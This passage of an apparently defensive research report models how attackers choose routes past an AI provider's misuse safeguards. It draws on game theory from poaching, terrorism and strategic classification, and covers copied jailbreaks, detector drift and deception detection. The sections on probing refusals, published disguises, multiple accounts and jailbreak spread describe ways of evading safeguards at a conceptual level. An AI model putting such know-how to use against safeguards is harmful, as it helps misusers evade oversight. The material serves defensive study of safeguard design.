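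Yang and colleagues assumed that the crimes rangers recorded were spread across the park in much the same way as all crimes. *CAPTURE* (Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) dropped that assumption and used a two-part model. The first part gives the probability that poachers attack a particular square kilometre, given the patrols there, the terrain and whether poachers attacked it before. The second gives the probability that rangers find signs of an attack, which is the chance that they patrol the square multiplied by the chance that they notice anything.

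Nobody observes all the attacks, so the researchers used a method called expectation maximisation. It estimates how likely an attack was in each square under the current model, then refits the model to those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The method treats squares that rangers didn't patrol as missing data instead of assuming they had no poaching.

The researchers tested CAPTURE on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda from 2003 to 2014. They measured how often each model gave a higher risk to a case in which rangers had found signs of poaching than to one in which they hadn't. For poaching of commercially valuable animals, CAPTURE ranked such pairs correctly about 75 per cent of the time. The subjective utility model, which takes the records at face value, did so 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

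The correction for missed snares explains only part of CAPTURE's improvement, because CAPTURE also used more information about the terrain and past attacks. The test data also came from rangers' records, so the scores don't measure how well the model predicts poaching that nobody found.

A provider could build a similar model, with one part for the routes attackers choose and another for what the safeguards catch. The model would also have to allow for false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues assume that every sign of poaching is real, but classifiers also block legitimate users, such as novelists and chemists.

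Such estimates may soon become inaccurate. In one category of poaching, the weight that CAPTURE gave to patrols changed from −1.78 in 2013 to −17.39 in 2014, which suggests that patrols deterred poachers far more in the second year. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) warns that even 20 years of patrol records may contain little useful data, because staffing, prices and land use change over time. For similar reasons, attempts against a provider's previous model may be a poor guide to the attackers it faces now.

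### One record, two populations

Even a complete and accurate record can be consistent with more than one mix of attackers. Suppose an audit shows that B receives exactly 19 per cent of attempts when A has 90 per cent coverage. If level-0 attackers choose B 10 per cent of the time, then 10 per cent of attackers must be strategic. If level-0 attackers choose B 19 per cent of the time, then no attackers are strategic. Both mixes would keep producing the same share of attempts on B, so collecting more data under the same policy can't show which is right.

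The provider can distinguish the two populations by changing the coverage. If it reduces coverage of A to 50 per cent, A becomes the better route and strategic attackers return to it. The share on B then falls to 0.9 × 10 per cent, or 9 per cent, in the population with 10 per cent strategic attackers, but stays at 19 per cent in the other.

The fall in B's share equals q whatever routes level-0 attackers choose, as long as their behaviour doesn't change. This also holds if the population includes level-1 and level-2 attackers who can't see the policy, because they choose the same routes before and after the change in coverage. With 1,000 audited attempts at each level of coverage, the estimate of q would be accurate to within about three percentage points.

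While the test runs, cutting coverage of A to 50 per cent raises the provider's expected loss from about 1.8 to 4.8 per attacker in the population with 10 per cent strategic attackers. A shorter test reduces the total loss, but attackers need time to discover the change.

*Game Theory on the Ground* (2020) shows why attackers might be slow to notice a change in coverage. Of 89,491 patrol observations in the same Ugandan park, 2,063 were of poaching and only 111 were of poachers themselves, so poachers probably seldom saw the rangers either. Detecting illegal activity and removing snares deterred later poaching more than extra patrolling did, presumably because poachers notice when a snare is gone. Attackers likewise learn about a provider's coverage mainly from refusals. If the provider measured the share of each type of attacker the day after changing its coverage, it would mistake strategic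 attackers who hadn't yet noticed the change for level-0 attackers.

### How many policies to try

If attackers make errors, the provider has to estimate how strongly they respond as well as how many do. Under quantal response, the logarithm of the ratio between the shares of attempts on two routes equals the difference between the routes' values to attackers, scaled by λ:

ln(share on A ÷ share on B) = u_A − u_B

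Suppose each route's value changes linearly with its coverage. With two routes, there are three unknowns: the slope of each line and the gap between the two values when neither route has any coverage. Each policy the provider tries gives one equation, so the provider needs to try three policies to find the unknowns.

*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) proves that three policies are also enough for any larger number of targets, provided the policies differ sufficiently from one another and the defender observes enough attacks under each. This is possible because attackers sometimes err and choose worse targets, so their choices give information about every target. If they never erred, their choices would show only which target they like best.

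In the two-route example, the provider can't determine all three numbers from three policies if total coverage stays at 100 per cent, because every point of coverage added to A is taken from B. Two policies are enough to predict what attackers would do under any other split of the same total. To predict how they would respond to a larger budget, the provider would have to try a policy with a different total.

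The proof also assumes that one response rule describes the whole population. A mixture of level-0 attackers and strategic attackers who make errors has more unknowns, including q, so the provider would need to observe more coverage levels.

Variety in the policies can matter more than the number of recorded attempts. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, studied how many observations a defender needs to predict attackers' responses. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee applies to policies like those already in the data. A provider that has always kept coverage of A near 90 per cent could have a million recorded attempts and still not know how attackers would respond at 50 per cent.

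### Copied jailbreaks, extra accounts and harmless testers

So far each attempt has represented one attacker making one decision. Suppose 150 of the 190 attempts on B repeat the same jailbreak, which most of the users copied. A mixture fitted to these attempts would count most of the copiers as strategic and treat 150 related choices as independent evidence. The provider could group near-identical attempts and add copiers as a separate type, but it should still count every attempt when estimating how much traffic B receives.

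Changing the coverage also helps here, because copiers who keep using the same jailbreak don't affect the difference between the two periods, although a newly circulating jailbreak would.

Extra accounts can also inflate the estimated share of strategic attackers. If 10 per cent of attackers are strategic and each uses three accounts, while every other attacker uses one, strategic attackers hold 25 per cent of attackers' accounts. A new account also lacks the history that the provider would use to update its view of that person.

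Yang and colleagues faced a version of this problem because rangers seldom learn who set a snare. They treated each anonymous crime as the work of a different poacher, and also used the histories of captured poachers, who they assumed would confess to everything. In simulations with 50 anonymous crimes and three captures per round, combining the two kinds of record led to good patrols faster than using either alone. The simulated poachers followed the same kind of model that the researchers were fitting, so real poachers would be a harder test. A provider might similarly combine its many records of unlinked attempts with a few cases in which investigators have traced all of one person's accounts.

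Harmless testers are harder to separate from attackers. Researchers, journalists and curious users try disguises to see whether the safeguards work, and may move to a weaker route just as a strategic attacker would, so changing the coverage doesn't distinguish them. Because B has only 10 per cent coverage, the correction multiplies every record there by ten. In the earlier example, 19 stopped attempts by harmless testers on B would raise the estimate of q from 10 to 24 per cent. Providers can exclude testers who work for them or who register in advance, but must identify the others from their requests, which may look exactly like an attacker's. Some attackers may also leave misleading records on purpose.

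### Estimates from terrorist attacks

*Modeling multi-target defender-attacker games with quantal response attack strategies* (2021) estimates a rationality parameter for attackers, which plays the role of λ, from the Global Terrorism Database and from data on the Urban Areas Security Initiative, a US programme that funds cities' defences. In the paper's model, the defender's expected loss rises as attackers become more rational, and approaches the loss against a perfect best responder.

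The recommended division of defences was also closer to the real one under the quantal response model than under the perfect-rationality model. This is better evidence about the officials who allocate the money than about terrorists, because officials may have divided it that way for political or administrative reasons, without any view of how attackers choose.

Zhang and Zhuang (2019), in *Modeling a Multi-target Attacker-defender Game with Multiple Attack Types*, also estimated their model's parameters from historical data on attacks and defence spending. They report that a policy that accounts for several types of attack has a lower expected loss than the historical allocation. They calculated that loss with the same model, so the result depends on whether the model describes attackers correctly.

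Successful attacks are easier to identify in terrorism data than in a provider's records, because bombings are public and a successful request for harmful help may look like any other conversation. But terrorism data may still omit plots that ended early, and a parameter estimated from terrorists' choices among cities wouldn't transfer to misusers' choices among routes.

### Fitting levels to jailbreak records

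Security models that use levels of reasoning have generally assumed what those levels are, as Aref and colleagues did. *Optimal Blends of History and Intelligence for Robust Antiterrorism Policy* (Latek, Mussavi Rizi and Alsheddi, 2011) simulated a terrorist cell based on the group behind a 1995 car bombing in Riyadh. It set the cell's leader to reason one step and the security agency two.

Latek and colleagues defined level 0 as following past or expert-designed strategies. This suggests that a provider could estimate level-0 behaviour from its own records of the routes people used before a safeguard existed. This would work only if those people weren't already responding to some other safeguard.

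A more recent model, from *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes attackers by what they want as well as how they choose. Each attacker has an intent, drawn from a probability distribution, and hides it with one or more skills, such as role-play, drawn from a distribution that depends on the intent. An attacker who uses the same skill for every intent resembles a level-0 attacker with a fixed habit. A best responder picks the skill that the safeguards catch least often for their intent.

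Comparing attempts separately for each intent could prevent a mistake in estimating q. Suppose that fraudsters take B 30 per cent of the time and people who want malware take it 5 per cent of the time, whatever the policy. If the two groups are equal in size, B receives 17.5 per cent of attempts. If fraudsters grow to 80 per cent of attackers, B's share rises to 25 per cent. A provider that had just raised coverage of A might think that attackers had switched to B in response, although nobody had changed route.

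Knowing the mix of intents also helps a provider allocate its budget. In the simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model, defending against one combination of intent and skill gives no protection against any other. Suppose there are ten skills and the budget covers five combinations fully, or more of them partially. Against best responders, the provider can stop 25 per cent of attempts if half of attackers share one intent, but only 5 per cent if ten intents are equally common. Wu and colleagues don't estimate the intents from records, and for simplicity they weight every intent equally in their experiments.

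Kim and colleagues listed learning attackers' behaviour from jailbreak records as one of the obstacles, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have fitted a level-k or cognitive hierarchy model to such records. The randomised Gandalf trial would be a good place to start, because it recorded successful prompts as well as blocked ones and varied the defences at random, which reduces the selection and identification problems. But a provider would still need to audit its own traffic to learn about the people who misuse its system.

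## Policies that hold when the attacker model is wrong

A provider that has estimated its mix of attackers can still be wrong in three ways. It may have the wrong shares, for example if it thinks 10 per cent of attackers are strategic when 30 per cent are. It may have the wrong level-0 rule, for example if naive attackers have learned of a new jailbreak and now take the indirect route far more often than the provider's old records suggest. Or it may have the wrong theory of choice, for example if it plans for perfect best responders when real attackers make errors or never see the policy. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Banks, Rios and Rios Insua, 2015) illustrates the last error with an auction in which a bidder doesn't know what kind of strategic analysis a rival will do before bidding.

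More records reduce errors in the estimated shares, but they may not reveal an error in the level-0 rule or the theory of choice unless the provider also varies its coverage. In the meantime, the provider needs a policy that does tolerably well even if the model is wrong.

### Worst-case loss and regret

Suppose again that each strategic attacker does ten times as much harm as a level-0 attacker on the same route. The provider knows only that the strategic share, q, lies between 5 and 30 per cent. If it covers the direct route, A, with probability c, and c is at least 0.625, its expected loss per attacker is

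(1 − q) × (9 − 8.4c) + q × 60c

The best policy changes from full coverage of A to the balanced split when q passes about 12 per cent. That threshold lies inside the range, so the provider can't choose between the two policies from the estimate alone.

A policy's worst-case loss is the largest loss it could produce anywhere in the range. Its regret is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for the true q. A provider can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, or the one with the smallest maximum regret, which is called the minimax regret policy.

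| Coverage of A | Loss if q is 5% | Loss if q is 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.57 | 18.42 | 4.5 |
| 73.4% | 4.89 | 15.20 | 1.3 |
| 62.5% | 5.44 | 13.88 | 1.9 |

The balanced split has the smallest worst-case loss, 13.88. The minimax regret policy is the one in the middle row, and the calculation is short. If q is 5 per cent, full coverage is best, and the regret from covering less is

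4.98 × (1 − c)

If q is 30 per cent, the balanced split is best, and the regret from covering more is

12.12 × (c − 0.625)

Raising c reduces one of these and increases the other, so the larger is smallest where they are equal, at c = 12.555 ÷ 17.1, or about 0.73. Both are then about 1.32. The provider can ignore values of q between the two ends because regret is always greatest at an end. This follows because the loss from any fixed policy is linear in q, while the loss from the best policy is the lower of two straight lines.

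Worst-case loss is the sensible standard when the provider couldn't tolerate the worst outcome even once, or when attackers can push the unknown quantity to its worst value themselves. But it ignores everything except the worst end of the range. If the lower limit for q fell from 5 per cent to zero, the provider would still choose the balanced split, even though it would lose 3.15 more per attacker than necessary if no attackers were strategic.

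Regret is a better standard when nobody is choosing the unknown quantity to hurt the provider and mistakes in either direction cause large losses. The share of strategic attackers, q, mostly fits this description. If the provider trusts its probabilities for different values of q, it needs neither standard and can minimise its expected loss, which here depends only on the average value of q. If every value from 5 to 30 per cent is equally likely, the average is 17.5 per cent. The balanced split then has an expected loss of 9.66 per attacker and the minimax regret policy 10.05, so the regret guarantee adds about 0.4 per attacker to the expected loss.

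### Errors the range leaves out

The guarantee of 1.32 covers only mistakes about q. If naive attackers take route A 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, and q is 30 per cent, the regret from covering A at 73.4 per cent rises to about 1.8. The provider can allow for this by repeating the calculation for every level-0 rule in which naive attackers take A between 50 and 90 per cent of the time. This changes the answer only slightly, to coverage of about 71 per cent and a maximum regret of 1.44.

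A wrong theory of how attackers choose does more damage. Suppose the strategic attackers can't see the policy and all take A. If they make up 30 per cent of the population, full coverage of A would lose only 0.42 per attacker, while 73.4 per cent coverage would lose about 10. Once the provider allows for this possibility as well as the original one, with naive attackers back at 90 per cent, the minimax regret policy moves to about 91 per cent coverage, with a maximum regret of 3.4. The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on which theories the provider considers, and even one far-fetched theory can change it substantially.

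The balanced split, by contrast, makes both routes equally damaging to the provider, so the provider loses 3.75 per level-0 attacker and 37.5 per strategic attacker whichever route they take. Those losses stay the same even if the provider is wrong about the level-0 rule or the theory of choice. The split doesn't protect the provider from having more strategic attackers than it expected, and it can lead to high regret when the attackers turn out to be easy to predict.

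### Bounds instead of probabilities

The level-k method of Rothschild and colleagues requires the provider to estimate probabilities, such as the probability r that an attacker learns the real policy before acting. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis*, by the same three researchers, uses bounds instead. The defender moves first, and the attacker receives an imperfect signal of that move. The analyst sets an upper and a lower limit for each uncertain quantity, then calculates the result for the worst combination of limits.

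In the earlier population of level-2 attackers, who all do equal harm, fully covering the indirect route, B, loses 10r per attacker, because the share r who learn the policy switch to A. If r could be anything from 10 to 50 per cent, the worst-case loss is 5, and the balanced split, at 3.75, is safer. If the provider can lower the upper limit on r to 30 per cent, the worst-case loss falls to 3, and fully covering B is better.

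The method also allows the players themselves to be cautious. Suppose an attacker thinks coverage of A is between 40 and 80 per cent, and coverage of B between 20 and 60 per cent. At the midpoints, A is worth 4 and B 3.6, so an attacker who plans for the average takes A. In the worst case, where coverage of both is at the top of its range, A is worth 2 and B 2.4, so a cautious attacker takes B. Two attackers with the same information and the same depth of reasoning can make opposite choices.

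Bounds on r don't protect the provider from a wrong guess about the attackers' level. If the attackers in the first example were really at level 1, they would all take A, and a provider that had put everything on B would lose 10 per attacker.

### Limiting the damage from attackers' mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues describe two competing ways to deal with attackers who aren't perfectly rational. One models how the attackers choose, as quantal response does, and the other uses robust methods that need no such model. MATCH, which Pita and colleagues designed, is a robust method.

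MATCH begins with the attacker's best response, then limits how much more the defender can lose if the attacker does something else. The limit is proportional to what the attacker gives up by making the worse choice:

extra loss to the defender ≤ β × loss to the attacker

The defender tolerates large losses from attackers' mistakes that would also hurt them badly, because those are less likely, but only small losses from mistakes that would barely hurt them. The defender doesn't have to estimate how often either kind happens.

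The table shows the effect by comparing three policies in the version of the two-route example where success on B harms the provider by only 2. The first policy relies on attackers always taking the better route, the second uses MATCH with β set to 1, and the third makes the provider's loss the same on both routes.

| Policy | Coverage of A | Loss if all take B, the better route | Loss if all take A | Loss under quantal response (λ = 0.5) |
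|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect best response | 63% | 1.26 | 3.70 | 2.5 |
| MATCH | 71.4% | 1.43 | 2.86 | 1.9 |
| Equal losses | 83.3% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Under MATCH, an attacker who takes A by mistake gets 1.43 less and increases the provider's loss by 1.43. Setting β to zero would give the equal-loss policy, and a very large β would give the policy for perfect best responders. The provider has little guidance for choosing β, but even a poor choice gives a policy between these two sensible extremes.

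In the guard experiments, MATCH beat ordinary quantal response but usually lost to the subjective utility model. A provider might therefore use MATCH while it has few records and switch to an estimated model when it has enough suitable ones.

### Quantal response as insurance

A provider can also plan for quantal response without believing that its attackers choose that way. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, call this insurance. They simulated computer networks of 8 and 16 machines with published security flaws. A defender disguises a decoy as one of the machines, chosen at random, and an attacker who knows the probabilities but not the outcome picks a machine to attack.

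The researchers calculated a quantal response policy for each of six values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each policy against attackers with all six values. They did this for both networks under each of two systems for scoring the flaws, for a total of 144 comparisons. In every one, the quantal response policy earned the defender more than the Stackelberg policy, which assumes that the attacker always responds optimally.

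The size of the gain is less clear. The abstract reports 46 to 175 per cent in the same sentence as the 144 cases, but those percentages come from a separate test of 25 payoff settings. In the one game for which the paper gives all 36 comparisons, the gain was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a total of about −77, or well under 1 per cent. Percentages of utility are also hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every payoff would change the percentages without changing anyone's best policy. The consistency of the result is more informative than the headline figure, as Rahman and colleagues say when they discuss its limits.

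### Why ties matter so much

In the game with all 36 comparisons, both policies placed decoys only among the same five machines, with almost identical probabilities, so the gain didn't come from guarding different machines. The Stackelberg policy made those five exactly equal in value to the attacker. The defender would get −76.92 if the attacker then chose the machine that was best for the defender, as the policy assumes. But a quantal response attacker chooses equally valuable options with equal probability, so each of the five received a fifth of the attacks and the defender got about −77.4.

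In general, the Stackelberg calculation overstates the policy's value by

best result among the tied targets − average result among the tied targets

The difference is large only if some of the tied targets matter much more to the defender than others. With the older scoring system, nine machines tied in the larger network, and the defender's results ranged from −63.1 to −91.7 across them. The defender had expected −63.1 and got about −80.

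In the two-route version where success on B harms the provider by only 2, a tiny change in the policy is enough to steer a perfect best responder to B, but not to reliably steer attackers who make errors. To send nine tenths of attackers with λ = 0.5 to B, the provider must make B worth about 4.4 more to them than A, which requires about 90 per cent coverage of A.

### The moderately noisy attacker

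In the smaller network, the attacker who did the most damage was somewhere between random and perfectly rational. Rahman and colleagues calculated that a defender who knew λ exactly could achieve at best −47.34 when λ was 0.1 and −51.19 when λ was 0.5. The best achievable result then rose towards −48.94 as attackers became perfectly rational.

A nearly random attacker wastes many attempts on targets of little value. A perfect best responder always attacks the most attractive target, so the defender can predict its choice and make that target the one the defender would least mind losing. An attacker between these extremes chooses valuable targets often enough to do harm, but its choices are too erratic for the defender to steer it toward less harmful ones.

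The two-route example follows the same pattern when success on B harms the provider by only 2. Even with the best policy for each case, the provider loses 1 against random attackers, 1.67 against attackers with λ = 0.5 and 1.25 against perfect best responders. Planning for a perfectly rational attacker is therefore not always the cautious choice, though it can be in other games. In the model based on terrorist attacks, for example, the defender's expected loss rose as attackers became more rational.

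### Insurance against other kinds of attacker

Rahman and colleagues also tested a fixed quantal response policy, with λ = 2, against 18 attackers, some of whom followed quite different rules. It beat the Stackelberg policy against 12 of them, including attackers with normally distributed errors and attackers who settled for any nearly-best target. Its largest advantage over the Stackelberg policy, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who chose whichever nearly-best target hurt the defender most.

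The policy did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against a level-1 attacker and three attackers that usually made a perfect best response but otherwise picked a target at random. On average, an attacker of the second kind is equivalent to a population of mostly perfectly strategic attackers and some random ones, which is close to the mixture in the two-route example. The policy therefore did slightly worse against a kind of population that a provider might well face. The result against the level-1 attacker depended on a tie. That attacker happened to choose the tied target that the defender preferred, so the Stackelberg policy achieved exactly its predicted result.

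Optimising over a range of λ values added little. The policy that maximised the average result over all six values was nearly identical to the one that maximised a close approximation of the worst result. Each improved on the fixed policy by about a tenth of a point against the most rational attackers.

Rahman and colleagues suggest a value from 2 to 10 for a provider that can't estimate λ, but that range applies only to their payoff scale. They also assume a single attack, exactly known payoffs, and errors that are independent across targets. The last assumption may not hold for routes to misuse, since an attacker who overestimates one disguise will probably overestimate similar ones.

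### Classifiers that expect everyone to be strategic

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) describes a similar problem with people who change what a classifier sees of them to get a favourable decision. The standard model assumes that they know the rule exactly and make a change only if the decision is worth the effort or expense. The paper shows that this model produces fragile classifiers.

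Suppose a provider uses a classifier to score applications for an access tier with fewer restrictions, admits everyone at or above a cut-off, and regularly retrains the classifier on the applications it receives. A classifier is stable if it is the best one for the applications people submit in response to it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that stable classifiers no longer exist if any share of the population isn't strategic.

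The reason is easiest to see when applicants are admitted on a single score. Strategic applicants improve their applications just enough to reach the cut-off, so those exactly at it are less deserving than their scores suggest. Admitting them makes sense only if the cut-off is stricter than it would be for unaltered applications. When everyone is strategic, a strict cut-off can last, because nobody remains just below it. If some applicants don't alter anything, deserving people remain just below it, and retraining lowers the cut-off to admit them. Strategic applicants then gather at the new cut-off, and they are less deserving than those who gathered at the old one. Eventually they aren't worth admitting, and retraining raises the cut-off again.

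People often don't respond the way the standard model predicts. If borrowers all did just enough to qualify, credit scores would bunch at lenders' cut-offs. In US data from 2003, when many lenders required a score of 620 for their best rates, the scores showed no jump at 620. New York school exam results did jump at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own pupils' scores, but the jump disappeared after the state reformed its grading. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the result, while attackers seldom have either advantage over a provider's safeguards.

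Planning for perfectly strategic people also burdens everyone else. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure a classifier's social burden, meaning the effort that people who deserve a favourable decision must make to get one. Within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the standard model leads to the classifier with the highest burden. If a provider set its cut-off by assuming that every applicant exaggerates, honest researchers would have to assemble more paperwork.

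Their alternative is a noisy response model, in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken version of the rule. Some people then overshoot the cut-off and others fall short, so the population changes smoothly when the rule does. Stable classifiers exist again, and the best cut-off is less strict. The decision-maker can estimate the amount of noise and the cost of making changes from information about individuals, before deploying any classifier. This would help a provider that wants to avoid experimenting on live traffic, although attackers are less likely than loan applicants to supply the information.

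### Attackers who reason further than the model

A provider that models attackers only up to level 2 has no description of a level 3 attacker. Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira (2025), in *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks*, calculate the damage such a gap can cause. In their example, an attacker sends false data from three machines in a network of ten, and a defender can monitor up to three machines.

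A level-0 defender picks machines to monitor at random. A defender at any higher level prepares for attackers at every level below its own, and minimises the worst damage that any of them could do plus the price of the sensors. The attacker at each level works out what the defender at the same level will do and makes the best response, which the defender's plan does not account for. The table compares the cost that each defender plans for with the damage that the attacker at the same level does.

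| Level of both sides | Cost the defender plans for | Damage the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 408 |
| 3 | 41 | 713 |
| 7 | 165 | 350 |
| 10 | 182 | 665 |
| 17 | 319 | 316 |

The level-1 defender underestimates its losses the most, suffering about 25 times the loss it planned for. The same error occurs on a smaller scale with the two routes. A level-1 provider covers A fully and expects to lose 0.6 per attacker, but a level-2 attacker takes B and causes a loss of 6.

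Reasoning a little further doesn't reliably help, since the level-3 defender suffers more damage than the level-1 defender. At level 17 the policies stop changing, and the planned cost matches the damage once the price of three sensors is included. By then, the defender in this network has the same policy as a worst-case planner who prepares for all 120 possible choices of three machines.

The study defines cognitive mismatch as either side being wrong about how the other reasons, and cognitive resonance as both being right. It proves that an attacker does the most damage when their level matches the defender's, and that a defender does at least as well one level above the attacker as at the same level. Both results follow almost directly from how the researchers defined the levels. A provider would also struggle to use them, because it would have to know the attacker's level to stay exactly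 one above it.

### Noticing an attacker without understanding them

Someone who reasons to a fixed depth can't simply model a deeper opponent. The opponent's plans include a model of that person, so the person would have to represent their own thinking from the outside. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *ℵ-IPOMDP* and ask whether a shallow reasoner can at least notice that something is wrong.

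They use a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver knows of two kinds of sender, selfish ones and ones that make random offers. The receiver gains by refusing a selfish sender's low offers, because the next offer will be higher. Refusing a random sender's offer doesn't affect later offers, so the receiver should accept every one.

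A sender who reasons one step further can exploit this by opening with a generous offer. A selfish sender would be very unlikely to do that, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts the offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. In simulations, the deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

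In an earlier version of the work, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy*, describe two checks that would expose the deception. One compares how often the opponent makes each choice with how often each known type would make it. The opponent passes as a given type only if, for every choice,

|observed frequency − expected frequency| ≤ δ × expected frequency

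where δ sets how strict the check is. A random sender should not make low offers ten times running. The other check compares the receiver's actual winnings with what it expected to win. If the opponent fits none of the known types, the receiver stops relying on its model and adopts a policy meant to hurt the opponent, even at some cost to itself. The prospect of that response deters deception, and in the simulations the two sides ended up with more equal shares.

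A deceiver who knows how the checks work can try to pass them, but to gain anything they must at some point do something that the type they are imitating would not do, or leave the victim with less than expected. Choosing δ is harder, because the receiver can use its known types to limit false alarms but has no examples of deeper reasoners to test how many it would miss.

A provider could use the check on choices to find accounts that act like a curious tester's for weeks and then change. The check on results is less practical, because the provider often doesn't know what it has lost. Punishment is also weaker than in the game, where the deceptive sender has no one else to play with. A banned attacker can open a new account or move to another provider, and a false alarm would punish an honest user.

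The same idea may work better when applied to the whole population. In the two-route example, suppose the provider models only level-0 attackers, who take B 10 per cent of the time, and strategic attackers, who see the policy. When coverage of A is 50 per cent, strategic attackers prefer A, so B should receive at most 10 per cent of attempts, whatever the mixture of the two types. If a large random audit finds that 30 per cent of attempts are on B, the provider knows that its model is wrong, even if it can't tell whether the cause is a copied jailbreak or attackers who reason in a way it hasn't considered. Until it finds out, it can use the balanced split, which gives the same loss whichever routes attackers prefer.

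## Attackers who learn, copy and disguise themselves

The provider's own policy can change the strategic share, q, which this report has so far treated as a fact about the population that the provider tries to discover. Attackers have more reason to study the safeguards when there is a badly guarded route to find, and people who would never study them can copy someone who has.

In the two-route example, a naive attacker gets 9 − 8.4c on average when coverage of the direct route, A, is c. An attacker who studies the safeguards and takes the better route gets 6c, as long as c is at least 0.625. The gain from studying is therefore

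14.4c − 9

This gain is zero at the balanced split and 5.4 when A has full coverage. Suppose everyone starts out naive, and the effort of studying the safeguards is spread evenly from 0 to 9 across attackers. Attackers study them if the gain exceeds the effort, so q becomes 1.6c − 1.

| Coverage of A | Attackers who study the safeguards | Provider's loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0% | 3.75 |
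| 81% | 30% | 2.98 |
| 100% | 60% | 3.84 |

A provider that treats q as fixed will keep switching between two policies. At the balanced split it finds no strategic attackers, so it moves all its coverage to A, expecting to lose 0.6 per attacker. Then 60 per cent of attackers become strategic, just above the 58 per cent threshold, so the provider moves back to the balanced split and attackers stop studying it. The provider never finds the best policy, at about 81 per cent coverage, because for any fixed q the best choice is one of the two extremes.

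### Learning, and whether to publish the policy

Attackers can learn the policy by probing it. A policy that fully covers one route is the easiest to discover, because one refusal on route A and one answer on the indirect route, B, reveal most of it. At the balanced split, an attacker gains nothing from learning the exact coverage of both routes.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that hiding a decision rule can backfire, which matters for a provider that hopes to slow this learning by keeping its safeguards secret. They study a decision-maker who uses a rule to accept or reject a series of people, such as university applicants, and corrects it after mistakes. Each person can alter what the decision-maker sees, within limits. People respond to the current rule if it is public, but if it is hidden they respond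 to an average of past rules. In that average, each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, so a γ close to 1 means a long memory.

Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes, partly because of this memory. People keep responding to a bad rule after the decision-maker corrects it, so the same mistake can recur for a time proportional to 1/(1 − γ), a factor of about ten if γ is 0.9.

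Secrecy also deprives the decision-maker of information. When the rule is public, people who can see that no alteration would get them accepted have no reason to alter their applications, so the decision-maker sees them as they are. People who have to guess the rule may alter their applications anyway. If several kinds of applicant can end up looking the same, the decision-maker learns little from a rejected application about which kind sent it, and the number of mistakes can grow roughly in proportion to the number of kinds.

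These are worst-case results, and their assumptions fit a provider poorly. The results assume that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision, but a provider seldom finds out whether a request it answered was harmful. They also assume that some rule exists that would classify everyone correctly once they had responded to it. The results fit access tiers best, where keeping the current rules secret would lead honest researchers to write their applications for last year's rules.

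For ordinary attempts at misuse, though, publishing the policy can increase the provider's losses. In the two-route example, the provider loses exactly what the attacker gains, so under any given policy an attacker with outdated beliefs can't do more damage than a well-informed one. With the earlier population of level-2 attackers, a fifth of whom discover the policy, the provider would lose 3.75 per attacker instead of 2 if it published the policy.

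Secrecy here also slows the provider's own learning. In the earlier section's test for strategic attackers, the provider cuts coverage of A from 90 to 50 per cent and counts how many attackers return to A. If attackers respond to an average of past daily coverage with γ at 0.9, none will return for 12 days. The provider could get its answer almost at once if it announced the change and attackers read and believed the announcement.

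Disclosure also helps honest users phrase their requests to avoid wrong refusals, and lets outside researchers check the provider's claims. Most of these benefits don't require publishing the coverage of each route. A provider can say what it forbids, how to appeal and how well its safeguards did in independent tests without revealing how it divides its reviewers' time. If it uses the balanced split, it can publish that too.

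### One discovery, many copies

An attacker who finds a way through can post it online, and others can use it without understanding the safeguards. Suppose route A has full coverage and 10 of 100 attackers are strategic, so the provider loses 1.14 per attacker. If one of the ten publishes a disguise that works on route B and 49 of the 90 naive attackers adopt it, the loss rises to 3.79 per attacker. This is slightly more than under the balanced split, even though the number of strategic attackers hasn't changed.

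*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies whether detectors can keep up as such methods spread. The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 honest requests, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the attempts are simulated from archived pages of a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. Half of the simulated users are novices, who choose a jailbreak with probability proportional to its votes, and half are experienced users, who favour jailbreaks whose votes are rising fastest.

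The equal split between novices and experienced users is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of the real mix. Both kinds of user also copy. The experienced ones follow the news more closely, but they have no model of the provider, so they would count as naive in the terms used here.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later. Piet and colleagues then retrained it every week, using labels from the previous week's detector. Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks and the one without retraining missed 4.2 per cent, with both wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of honest requests. Having people label every request would have been no more accurate.

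This worked because the popular jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector started from enough data. When it started from one week of data instead of a month, and wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest requests, weekly retraining caught 97.3 per cent of jailbreaks, while monthly retraining caught 95.6 per cent, almost the same as no retraining.

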